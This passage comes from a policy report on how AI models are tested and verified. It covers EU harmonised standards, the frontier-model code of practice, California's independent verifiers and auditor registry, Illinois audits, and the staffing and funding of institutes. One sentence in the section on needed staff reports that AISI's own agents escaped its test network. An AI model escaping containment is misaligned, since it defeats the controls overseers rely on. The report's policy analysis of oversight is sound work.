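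The objectors had a good legal point, because the Act's duties don't depend on the standards. But a company without a standard has to guess what an "appropriate" level of accuracy means and defend its guess to an inspector. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), which draws on interviews with 23 European organisations that develop AI, calls harmonised standards the cornerstone of efficient compliance. The postponement spared companies that guesswork, but left job applicants and borrowers without the new protections for another 16 months.

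### Two court rulings

Harmonised standards are private documents, but the EU's Court of Justice treats them as part of EU law once the Commission has cited them.

The Court of Justice, which interprets only EU law, agreed in 2016 to interpret a European standard because the Commission had requested the standard, supervised its development and cited it. The case was a dispute between an Irish builder, James Elliott Construction, and a supplier of crushed stone. The stone contained pyrite, which swelled and damaged a youth centre in Dublin, and the Irish courts asked how to interpret the European standard for such stone.

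The court also held that the presumption of conformity didn't bind an Irish judge deciding whether the stone was fit for purpose under a sales contract. Following a standard can therefore protect a company from regulators without protecting it from a customer who sues.

The second ruling, in 2024, concerned public access to standards. Public.Resource.Org, a Californian non-profit that publishes legal texts, and the Irish group Right to Know had asked the Commission for four standards, three on toys and one on nickel. The Commission refused, citing the standards bodies' copyright. The court found an overriding public interest in disclosure, because people must be able to read the law. In June 2026 iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) still listed EN 18286 for sale, but the Commission hadn't yet cited it. Under the ruling, people can ask the Commission for a copy.

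These rulings make quick revision harder. The Commission has to carefully check any text that will become part of the law, and after the 2016 ruling it wrote new guidance for its reviewers and began citing standards in the legislative series of the Official Journal. Each citation also applies to only one edition, in this case EN 18286:2026. If JTC 21 publishes a better edition, companies that follow it get no presumption of conformity until the Commission has reviewed and cited it. Euro NCAP avoids these steps because its star ratings have no legal force.

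A cited standard can also lose its status. If Parliament or a member state objects that the standard doesn't fully satisfy the law, the Commission can restrict or withdraw the citation.

AI tests would fit this system badly, because the Commission's checklist calls for wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices and for tests that other people can reproduce. A grade like AILuminate's, which depends on secret prompts and judges, would have trouble meeting those conditions. If the prompts were part of the standard, the public might have a right to see them. An institute could probably keep them secret by putting the method in the standard and the prompts in a separate document, but the Commission would then give legal force to a test whose content could change after its review.

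### Who writes the standards

Experts join JTC 21 through their national standards bodies. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, that seven Commission officials were registered in February 2026 to observe and advise the committee. It said they couldn't vote and didn't draft the standards.

The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry in September 2025 after a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI standards process faces probe* (2025). The group said a few large companies dominated the work. The Commission replied that, in a survey by the committee's inclusiveness group, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

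Outsiders can't check either claim. The standards bodies' online platform shows which national body appointed each expert, but not the expert's employer or consulting clients. The survey results are on the same platform, behind a login. A consultant who works for AI companies might have counted as an independent.

Corporate Europe Observatory wanted the Commission to apply the conflict-of-interest rules it uses for its own expert groups. The Commission objected that those rules would exclude AI companies and deprive the committee of expertise it needs. This is a fair objection to banning industry experts, but it doesn't explain why the public can't know who employs them.

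The European Ombudsman, Anjinho, pointed out in a letter to the Commission's president that the 2024 ruling covered finished standards and left open whether the public could see minutes and lists of participants (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026). In November she asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

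Taking part is expensive because the work lasts for years. The EU subsidises four organisations that represent groups with less money:

| Organisation | Whom it represents | Average EU grants a year, for standards on all subjects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small Business Standards | Small firms | €1.65 million |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 |
| European Trade Union Confederation | Workers | €366,000 |

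These grants do give their recipients some influence. Small Business Standards leads the working group responsible for EN 18286, and ANEC contributed to that standard from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). ECOS mostly monitors the AI work. A separate EU programme has given more than €7 million to over 900 individual standards experts, an average of about €7,800 each. That could pay for travel to meetings but not for a year's work.

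Companies outside the committee also had trouble preparing. According to the AI Standards Hub, before the first drafts became public, people needed inside access or had to piece together minutes and work programmes to get a clear picture of the upcoming standards.

### The code for frontier models

The code of practice has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is for developers of models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the Commission can change that figure without a new Act. The Act called for a code by May 2025, and the experts published it on 10 July, about ten weeks late.

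The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* requires developers to examine at least four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and large-scale manipulation. For each one, a developer runs evaluations, such as benchmarks, red teaming and uplift studies, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The developer compares the results with risk tiers it set in advance, allows a safety margin, and goes ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable. It reports its reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

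The developer must also have qualified outsiders evaluate the model. It can skip this if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one already assessed, or if the developer has searched properly and found nobody suitable.

Heron's developer could set a tier at a doubling of novices' success in the biology simulation, and another signatory could set its own at a tripling. Both tiers would be measurable, as the code requires. The AI Office can question a developer's choice, but the code improves the companies' own frameworks without setting a common threshold.

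#### "State of the art"

The code often requires methods that are at least "state of the art", which it defines roughly as the forefront of research and technology, beyond ordinary good practice. A developer may use a less advanced method only if it conclusively rules out the danger.

Tying the requirements to the state of the art lets them change without anyone redrafting them. If researchers publish a much better way to draw out a model's full abilities in March, a developer that tests a model in June should use it or something equally good. But the developer can't look up whether its method qualifies, and the AI Office may not give its view until the model is on sale. Developers also do much of the leading research, so they help decide what counts as state of the art.

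Each developer must review its safety framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework no longer works. It must record what it changed and why, and send the new version to the AI Office within five business days. This is stricter than the annual reviews most companies had voluntarily promised, because the AI Office sees every version.

Revisions to the code itself are less certain. The Act directs the AI Office to encourage and help with them, especially as new standards emerge. Since signing is voluntary, a developer could presumably refuse to sign a stricter version.

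#### Signatories and fines

By August 2025 more than two dozen companies had signed the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, complaining that the code created legal uncertainty for developers.

Developers can rely on the safety chapter to comply with the Act's duties for the most advanced models, according to the European Commission (2025). Those that haven't signed it must show that they comply by other adequate means. However, signatories don't get a presumption of conformity, which only harmonised standards provide, according to the Commission's FAQ. If the AI Office doubts that Heron is safe enough, its developer can point to what it did under the code, but the law doesn't require officials to presume that this was enough.

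Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million, whereas the maximum under California's law is $1 million per violation. The Commission must take a developer's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine, so signing may reduce the amount. Signing doesn't protect a developer that breaks the code or stop people harmed by a model from suing.

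*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents had occurred, how they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. Three campaign groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, urged EU leaders to go further if necessary, with measures ranging from testing the models to fining the developers or removing models from the market. They pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to develop its own ways of checking claims about computing power and test results.

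### The proposed task force on evaluations

The code tells developers to evaluate their models well, but no EU body publishes regular updates on how to do it. Before the experts had written the code, *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) proposed a task force of independent researchers that would publish new evaluation standards about once a year, or sooner after an official warning about a new risk. The task force would also approve outside evaluators and audit evaluations by those evaluators, the developers and the AI Office.

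They wanted the standards to promote four qualities:

- **Internal validity:** the result is true within the test and doesn't depend on an accident such as how someone phrased the questions.
- **External validity:** the result is a good guide to what happens outside the test. Meta, for example, had tested whether Llama 3 would comply with harmful requests, but not what it would do once someone had cheaply removed its safeguards.
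- **Reproducibility:** another run with the same data, code and conditions gives a consistent result.
- **Portability:** testers at other institutions can run the evaluation on their own equipment without rebuilding it.

The task force could have belonged to either of two bodies created by the AI Act. The Scientific Panel advises the AI Office, and its members must be independent of industry. The Advisory Forum can include industry experts and has a permanent seat for CEN, which would have linked the task force to international standards work. Paskov and colleagues expected problems with either choice, because the task force might not match industry salaries, and rules on consensus and conflicts of interest could slow it down. They also warned that official standards could give people a false sense that the risks were under control.

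Both host bodies now exist, but there is no sign of the task force in either. At its second meeting, on 16 November 2026, the Advisory Forum elected its chairs, adopted its rules of procedure and discussed AI companions and AI agents as possible subjects for its advice.

Some of the proposal's aims have become part of the code anyway. The safety chapter requires internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. These terms are common in research, so the code's drafters may not have taken them from Paskov and colleagues. A template for company safety frameworks that METR published in August 2025 includes the same three requirements, and METR says a later version draws mainly on the chapter. For now, each developer decides how to apply the requirements to its own tests, and the AI Office has to judge afterwards whether it did so well enough.

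## California's independent verification organisations

California's Senate Bill 813 lets the state designate private assessors, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), that have shown they can judge the risks of AI systems. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026. Developers don't have to hire an IVO, and the law sets no pass mark for models. One earlier version of the bill would have protected developers of certified models from injury lawsuits, and another would have created a state commission to write safety standards.

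### Regulatory markets

The idea behind the law comes from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar now at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic. In 2019 they proposed "regulatory markets", in which the government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate, and licenses private regulators to achieve it. Every company in the industry must hire a licensed regulator but can choose which one. The private regulators write the detailed rules, inspect their clients, and compete on price and on imposing less needless work. Hadfield and Clark expected them to hire better technical staff than a government can and to improve their methods faster.

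The main worry is that companies will choose whichever regulator passes models most easily, and the others may have to lower their standards to compete. Hadfield and Clark propose that the government check whether each private regulator's clients achieve the required outcome, and withdraw the licence of any regulator whose clients don't.

Judging regulators by their clients' accidents should work where accidents are common. Suppose the government allows delivery robots to cause one injury per million kilometres. If one regulator's clients cause 0.8 and another's cause 1.4, officials will soon know whose licence to withdraw. Catastrophes are too rare for this. Suppose a strict regulator's clients have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing one each year, and a lenient regulator's clients have a 1 in 100 chance. Over five years, the strict regulator has a 99.5 per cent chance of seeing no catastrophes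 and the lenient one has a 95 per cent chance, so officials could learn almost nothing from five years without a catastrophe about which regulator was stricter. They would have to look at near misses instead, or retest some of the models that each regulator had passed. That would require skilled testers in government, although one attraction of the market was that the government would need fewer of them.

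### How the bill changed

SB 813 began in February 2025 as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep patients' records. A month later its author, State Senator Jerry McNerney, replaced the whole text. The successive versions, collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), gave verifiers and their certificates very different roles:

| Version | Who approves verifiers | Who chooses the tests | Effect in an injury lawsuit |
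| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2025 | Attorney General | Each verifier | A certificate is a defence |
| May 2025 | Attorney General | Each verifier, under the Attorney General's minimum requirements | A certificate creates a presumption of reasonable care |
| January 2026 | A new state commission | Each verifier | None stated |
| July 2026 | A state agency, using the commission's criteria | The commission | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |
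| Final act | Government Operations Agency | Each verifier, subject to the agency's criteria | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |

#### The defence in lawsuits

The 2025 versions were the closest to Hadfield and Clark's idea. Verifiers, then called multistakeholder regulatory organisations, would have applied for renewable three-year terms by submitting a plan for dealing with dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that escape control. They would have certified models that met their requirements and withdrawn certificates from those that stopped meeting them. Developers could have stayed out, but legal protection would have given them a reason to take part.

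Suppose a criminal uses Heron, the invented model from earlier sections, to disable a hospital's computers, and an injured patient sues the developer. Under the March 2025 text, the developer could have defended itself by showing that Heron had a certificate on the day of the injury. On 29 April, the Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill with amendments that weakened this defence. Under the amended text, the court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care, but the patient could have won by proving otherwise. The Senate Appropriations Committee held the bill in May, which stopped it for the year.

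McNerney brought SB 813 back in January 2026 without the liability clause. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) lists the change as an author's amendment and records no reason or request for it. The clause had an obvious weakness, since a lenient certificate would have made an injured patient's lawsuit harder to win or ruled it out. The Senate passed the new version 31 to 7.

#### The commission

In June, Sen. Jerry McNerney and Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan agreed to make his bill, SB 813, and hers, AB 1405, work together. SB 813 would now create a seven-member commission with two kinds of voluntary standard. Minimum standards would show whether an AI system met state law, and advanced standards would show whether it went well beyond it. IVOs would specialise in the advanced standards. *Sen. McNerney and Asm. Bauer-Kahan Partner on AI Safety Standards and Verification*, from McNerney's office,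 compared the plan to LEED, a voluntary rating for green buildings.

This version would have come closest to creating a benchmarking institute. The philanthropic organisation Omidyar Network even described it as a "benchmarking system", in a letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quotes. The committee's analysis, from 1 July, also records who wanted changes and why:

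- The California Chamber of Commerce said no seven people could know enough to judge standards for fields as different as healthcare, transport and cybersecurity. It also wanted to know whether the standards would be advice or binding rules, and whether the public could comment on them and challenge them in court.
- TechNet, a technology trade association, feared that California's standards would conflict with similar schemes in Ohio and Connecticut.
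- Encode, an AI advocacy group, objected that the governor would appoint too many of the commissioners. McNerney agreed to let each house of the legislature choose one.

The committee's amendments also required the commission to review its standards "regularly" instead of at least once a year, so that it wouldn't be constantly reviewing a growing number of documents. This was a sensible way to save work, but it removed the only deadline for revision. The same amendments added the clause making an audit relevant but not conclusive in a lawsuit. The analysis attributes both changes to feedback from stakeholders it doesn't name.

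On 24 August, six days before the final vote, McNerney removed the commission and both kinds of standard from the bill and gave the work to the Government Operations Agency, helped by working groups. The committee's analysis had suggested working groups or more staff to address the Chamber's complaint about expertise, but removing the commission went much further. LegiScan again lists this as the author's amendment, so there is no proof that the Chamber's objection caused it.

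The bill also lost smaller provisions. One would have required the commission to publish when each standard was adopted and last revised, and which state law it applied to. That would have helped developers plan. Another would have given independent experts a formal way to propose advanced standards.

#### The last two changes

Another amendment two days later changed what counts as an audit. In the text of 24 August, an auditor would have assessed whether a model met the law's minimum safety requirements. In the final act, the auditor instead assesses the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a developer needs to comply with the law.

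The amendment also loosened the rules on financial independence. The earlier text defined an IVO as having no financial, operational or management dependence on the company it assessed. The final act requires the agency to consider whether an IVO is free of operational and management dependence, but leaves out the word "financial". An IVO may charge the company market rates as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The act provides no other funding for assessments, so a ban on financial dependence might have left few organisations able to do the work. But an IVO that gets most of its income from one developer could now qualify.

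On 30 August the bill passed the Assembly by 67 votes to 6, and no senator voted against it.

### What the act requires

An organisation that wants to become an IVO must show the agency its qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. The agency must consider whether the applicant can assess the risks of an AI system in operation, has staff with enough technical expertise, and manages its conflicts of interest. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO that take account of misleading statements, poor records, weak cybersecurity and failures to follow appropriate standards.

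California's agency looks for existing standards it can use rather than writing the tests itself. Working groups, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, advise it. The agency must regularly review its criteria for independent verification organisations (IVOs) and revise them as the technology and best practice change. Each IVO reports once a year to the agency and the legislature, summarising its methods and any changes in its funding or governance that affect its independence. It may redact sensitive details if it explains the redaction.

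This arrangement lets tests change quickly. An IVO could replace a saturated biology benchmark in February, and the act wouldn't require it to tell the agency until its next annual report. However, two IVOs could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. From the results of Heron's novice trial, one IVO might use the best estimate and find that the model exceeds the threshold, while another might require the whole confidence interval to be above the threshold and pass the model. Both methods are reasonable, and the act doesn't require the agency to choose between them.

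The act keeps the competing verifiers from Hadfield and Clark's plan, but government does not set the outcome they must achieve, and companies do not have to hire one. Without a required outcome, the agency will find it hard to show that an IVO has been too lenient.

### The auditor registry

California had tried several times to require AI audits. In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits of the largest developers. According to Lawfare, he argued that the bill didn't suit the pace of technological change. Legislators later removed an annual audit requirement from a draft of SB 53, the 2025 law that makes developers publish safety frameworks. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) warned that without outside verification, the state might enforce the law only in egregious cases.

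Business groups argued that AI auditors had no agreed procedures and no professional body to discipline them. The Assembly committee concluded that this was the main obstacle to compulsory audits. AB 1405, which Newsom signed on the same day as SB 813, is meant to remove that obstacle.

From 1 January 2029, only a registered auditor may offer, sell or conduct an audit of the controls a company uses to comply with California's AI laws. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* sets out the main rules. Auditors can't take a job if a financial or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, and they can't evaluate their own earlier work. They can't assign anyone to an audit who, within the past 12 months, was responsible for its subject at the same company. In their reports, they must state the limits of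 the audit, whether the company followed its own safety standards, and how it should fix any deficiencies. They must keep the reports for at least ten years.

These rules are stricter than SB 813's and apply to IVOs whenever they carry out such audits. If an auditor breaks these rules, the state can remove it from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General.

Nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom ordered the agency to move faster. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* gives the new deadlines for the IVO criteria and the registry. California's dates, with those of a similar law in Illinois, are now:

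| Date | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| 1 January 2027 | SB 813 takes effect |
| 1 May 2027 | The agency publishes its requirements and criteria for IVOs, eight months before the act's own deadline |
| 1 December 2027 | The agency completes the main work on the auditor registry |
| 2028 | Compulsory annual audits begin in Illinois |
| 1 January 2029 | Registration becomes compulsory for auditors in California |

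### SB 53's yearly recommendations

To keep SB 53's scope up to date, California's Department of Technology must recommend to the legislature, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to change the law's definitions of a frontier model and of the developers it covers. The department must consider whether developers could tell before training a model that the law would apply to them. The law currently defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the figure at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

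Developers get some warning of any change, because the department publishes its advice first and only the legislature can act on it. But the legislature can ignore the advice. The clause covers only definitions, so nobody has to recommend changes to the tests or thresholds in developers' frameworks.

In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify*, a study of how to put SB 53 into practice (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026). It presents the law as a way to reduce both the risk of entrenching bad policy by regulating early and the risk of leaving people unprotected by regulating late. SB 53 lets companies design their own safeguards, but requires them to disclose evidence that officials can check and use to write better laws. The study finds that California's early choices will matter for years, especially which companies it covers,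 how much detail it expects in their frameworks, and how it sorts incident reports. It also concludes that SB 53 won't be enough, and that California needs stronger evaluators, fuller reporting of serious incidents, and a response to AI systems that might fully automate AI research.

The field is small, and three people who worked on the study have since changed jobs within it. One author, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, now works for Anthropic, another works for the California office that receives incident reports, and one of the study's advisers has moved to OpenAI.

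### Illinois and the FRONTIER Act

Illinois has done the reverse of California by requiring audits without deciding who is qualified to carry them out. Under a law that Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. The auditor can see anything it reasonably needs. It reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, describes any material departures and assesses the company's internal controls. State officials can read the full report, and the developer must publish a summary. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill.

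*Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?* (2026), an opinion article in The Korea Times, points out that Illinois's law creates no licence, registry or disciplinary board for auditors. Auditors need relevant competence and can't share a financial interest with the developer. The article argues that large accounting firms know how to check a company against its written procedures but lack a method for frontier models. Specialist AI testers have the technical knowledge, but many have research relationships with the developers. California's registry could help fill this gap.

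The Illinois audit mainly checks whether a developer has kept its own promises. If Heron's developer sets its biology threshold at a tenfold increase in novices' success, an auditor can confirm that it ran the promised tests and acted on the result. The law doesn't require the auditor to decide whether tenfold is too high.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, an independent organisation would have to determine that a company's safety protocols were rigorous enough to keep catastrophic risk to acceptable levels, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the bill, H.R. 9925, on 23 July with five cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced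 in House*, describes it as a stand-alone bill taken from the broader Great American AI Act. OpenAI supports the audits but hasn't endorsed the whole bill.

Fathom (2026), the non-profit that sponsored SB 813, says the federal bill would license competing verifiers, let them improve their methods, and allow the government to revoke the licence of any verifier whose work proves inadequate in practice. Fathom has promoted this model for years and welcomes the bill, but wants the government to have more power to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. The earlier discussion draft would have required developers to hire a licensed verifier twice a year and allowed the federal testing centre, CAISI, to refer problems to the US Attorney General.

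This is much closer to a regulatory market than SB 813 is, because it combines a required outcome, licensed competitors and compulsory verification. But the required outcome is vague. Unless a regulator defines "acceptable", the verifiers will have to, and the developers who choose them will prefer a lenient definition.

### The November recommendations

In the autumn, Hadfield was one of four outside experts who advised California on its next steps. The proposals in the resulting report, published in November, would restore much of what SB 813 had lost. The state would set baseline standards, and developers would have to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* explains that licensed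 IVOs would turn the standards into test procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings.

The state would be able to revoke an IVO's licence, and the report recommends that it consider assigning evaluators to developers. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, assignment is meant to maintain independence. It would also prevent IVOs from winning clients by being lenient. But developers would no longer choose among regulators, so the scheme would lose much of the competition that Hadfield and Clark wanted.

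None of this is law yet. Legislators can introduce bills when they return on 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers, but the statement CalMatters quotes doesn't mention compulsory verification.

### What a certificate is worth

SB 813 no longer offers a formal certificate, but a developer could still advertise a favourable report from an IVO. The legal benefit would be small. Under the act, an audit performed to an identified standard is relevant in a lawsuit, which should stop the other side from arguing that the court must ignore it. Mondaq suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor, although the meaning of the clause is unclear. A developer that pays an IVO to test a model for biological risk can't be sure the clause applies, because the act defines only one kind of audit, a check on internal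 controls.

Some invented figures illustrate how much the changes to the bill matter. Suppose an audit costs $1 million, and Heron's developer has a 1 per cent chance each year of facing a $500 million lawsuit that it would lose half the time. Its expected loss is $2.5 million a year. A complete defence would remove that loss, so the audit would be worth buying. If an audit that is merely relevant reduces the chance of losing from 50 to 45 per cent, it saves only $250,000 a year.

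An audit could hurt the developer that buys it. If the report lists a weakness and the developer doesn't fix it, an injured person could use the report to show that the developer knew about the danger. This risk gives an audited developer a good reason to fix what the auditor finds, but it also gives a less careful developer a reason not to buy an audit.

Customers and investors may value a favourable report, but they would need to know which tests the IVO used and how strict it was. Even a strict IVO can't promise much about how a model will behave after release. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that results mean much outside a test's specific settings.

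For now, the best commercial reason to hire a California-approved auditor may be that Illinois will require large developers to pay for an audit from 2028. SB 813 requires the agency to accept equivalent work where practicable, so one well-designed audit might count in both states.

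## Who would staff the institute and who would pay for it

A testing institute has to hire from the same few people as the developers, and the developers have most of the money. The bodies described so far deal with this in different ways. The table adds one more, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which is funded by a compulsory levy and inspects the firms that audit American public companies.

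| Body | Who pays | Yearly budget | Staff | Who chooses its leaders | Who can cut the money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CAISSI, formerly CAISI (US) | Taxpayers | $10–15 million | Less than a third of AISI's | The administration | Congress and the administration |
| AISI (UK) | Taxpayers | £66 million, before new money in the 2026 Budget | More than 100 technical staff, plus others | Ministers | Ministers and Parliament |
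| PCAOB (US) | Public companies and brokers, by law | $362 million | 817 expected at the end of 2026 | SEC | SEC |
| FINRA (US) | Member firms | More than $1 billion | About 4,000 | Member firms elect 7 of 22 governors | FINRA's board, and the SEC can suspend a new fee |
| Euro NCAP | Members, and whoever nominates a car | Depends on the number of tests | Outside laboratories run the tests | Member organisations | Members and sponsors |
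| EU committee on AI standards | Mostly the experts' employers, with some EU grants | No single budget | Experts sent by national bodies | National standards bodies | Each employer |
| California's IVOs | The developer under assessment | Fees per assessment | None designated yet | Their owners | The developer, by hiring another IVO |
| SAFA, as reported | Presumably its founders | Not set | None yet | Undecided | Any founder that leaves |

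An institute's independence depends more on who can cut its funding than on who provides it. A developer that dislikes an IVO's report can hire a different IVO next year, but a public company that dislikes the PCAOB still has to pay the levy that funds it. CAISSI takes no money from developers, yet the White House removed its director and stopped its reports.

The gap between the two government institutes may soon grow. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promises AISI another £120 million but does not say over how many years. If spread over three years, the money would raise AISI's annual budget from £66 million to £106 million.

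### The people it needs

Testing Heron, the invented model, for biological risk takes several professions. A biologist designs a harmless task that resembles the dangerous one, and a statistician decides how many novices to recruit. Machine-learning engineers draw out everything the model can do, while red-teamers attack its safeguards. Security staff have to keep the model inside the test network, which AISI's own agents escaped in 2026. Checking compliance takes people who can read board minutes and interview employees. Lawyers have to draft a pass mark that a developer can't easily overturn in court.

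*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates that probably only a few hundred people do this work full time at specialist non-profits and government institutes. It puts METR's staff at between 21 and 50, and that of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, at 15 to 20. An institute that hired 150 experienced testers would take a large share of the field, including some of the people best able to check its work, so it would have to train many of its testers itself.

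### What they cost

Most AISI offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000 (about $190,000) a year, including base salary and a technical allowance, according to a copy of its job advertisements on Jobs Radar. AISI adds a pension contribution of almost 29 per cent. The maximum on the general pay scale for American civil servants is just under $200,000.

Anthropic's advertisements for research posts in San Francisco in 2025 often started at about $315,000, not counting shares. AISI's best-paid recruits would earn about 60 per cent of that. The comparison covers only one company and is more than a year old, and salaries are usually lower in London than in California. Including shares would make the gap larger. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in July 2026 that recruiting these experts into government was especially hard because they could easily earn more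 elsewhere, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

The PCAOB also had to compete with private employers for accountants. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created it in 2002 after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, lets it pay salaries comparable to those in the private sector. Its personnel budget for 2026 is $272.9 million, or roughly $325,000 per employee. At that average, the $10 million that Congress gives CAISI would pay for about 31 employees, with no money left for computers.

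High pay also attracts criticism. The PCAOB's chair earned $672,676 a year until 2025. *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move* (Ho, 2025) reports that the 2026 figure is expected to be about $323,000. SEC chair Paul Atkins, who had objected to the salaries as a commissioner in 2007, said the cut brought them closer to "the ethos of public service", according to CFO Dive. Most of the staff kept their salaries, and hiring good testers matters more to an institute than having a highly paid board.

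### Ways to close the gap

A special pay scale is the simplest remedy for permanent staff. Paying 50 specialists an extra $125,000 each would cost about $6 million a year, which is more than half of what Congress gives CAISI but about 7 per cent of AISI's budget.

People recruited from AI developers usually own shares in their former employer. Brundage and colleagues would bar the lead auditor from directly holding shares in the company being audited, and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. They don't want to exclude all shareholders, because that might leave too few qualified people. Shares in a private company are also difficult to sell. An institute could hire someone who still owns shares in a developer and keep them away from that developer's models until they had sold.

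Kratsios suggested "tours of duty", in which experts work for the government for a limited time. AISI's job advertisements also mention secondments. A secondee brings recent knowledge and costs the institute little if the employer keeps paying the salary. But someone on loan from OpenAI has a reason to be lenient with OpenAI and shouldn't see Anthropic's secrets. Secondees from developers could build general testing software, while those from universities, hospitals or cyber agencies could also test models.

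The institute could also contract work out to specialist firms, which suits skills it needs only occasionally. Financial regulators often doubt an audit firm's independence when one client provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of its fees. Brundage and colleagues point out that such a limit may not work for frontier AI, because there are so few clients. A firm that earned all its income in equal shares from six developers would get 17 per cent from each, which is above both limits. The firm could take other customers to reduce that share, or the institute could pay the firm so that the developers don't. A firm that tests a developer's model also shouldn't sell consulting to that developer.

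Fellowships are probably the cheapest way to get more testers, though new fellows can't replace experienced testers immediately. Brundage and colleagues suggest training graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and professors, many of whom already have the technical skills and could use the income. Many fellows will later want jobs at AI developers, so they should report any job talks with a developer and stop testing its models when the talks begin. They should also disclose research grants from AI companies.

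#### Cooling-off periods

Brundage and colleagues recommend a cooling-off period for people moving from a developer to a job assessing it, and for people moving the other way. California's audit law applies only to people moving into auditing, and only if they were responsible for the subject of the audit within the past 12 months.

A long ban on hiring former employees of AI developers would protect the institute's reputation but waste knowledge that quickly goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a recent employee could work as a subcontractor on a narrow technical question, under a lead auditor without the same ties. A tester who had just passed Heron also shouldn't be able to leave and join its developer the next month. The institute might have to pay departing testers while they are barred from such jobs, since otherwise many good candidates would refuse to work there.

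Clear rules would also help recruits. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became CAISI's director. Whatever the reasons for his removal, he and the White House would have known beforehand whether his old job ruled him out if there had been a published rule on former employees.

### Computers and models

Good testers can do little without computing power. AISI advertises priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of it. AISI also needs access to the models, which the developers control.

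A tester that refuses developers' money still isn't fully independent, because a developer can withdraw access after a harsh report as easily as it could withdraw money. Brundage and colleagues describe this as an implicit pressure on today's evaluators, who depend on good relations with developers to get access to the next model.

Developers sometimes contribute model credits instead of money. A new British laboratory for AI and biosecurity, separate from AISI, will get £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. Credits are reasonable support for a laboratory that uses AI to detect disease, but a body that has to judge the same two companies' models should not be funded this way. It should buy its own computing power and have its access to models written into law or a long contract.

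### Four ways to pay

**Government budgets** don't depend on developers' goodwill, and a government institute can use secret intelligence, but politicians can underfund it. CAISI received $10 million a year for the three fiscal years to 2026, according to FedScoop, while the models it tested improved enormously. Representative Jay Obernolte thinks it needs closer to $100 million a year. He offered an amendment for that amount but withdrew it because nobody could say exactly what CAISI would need.

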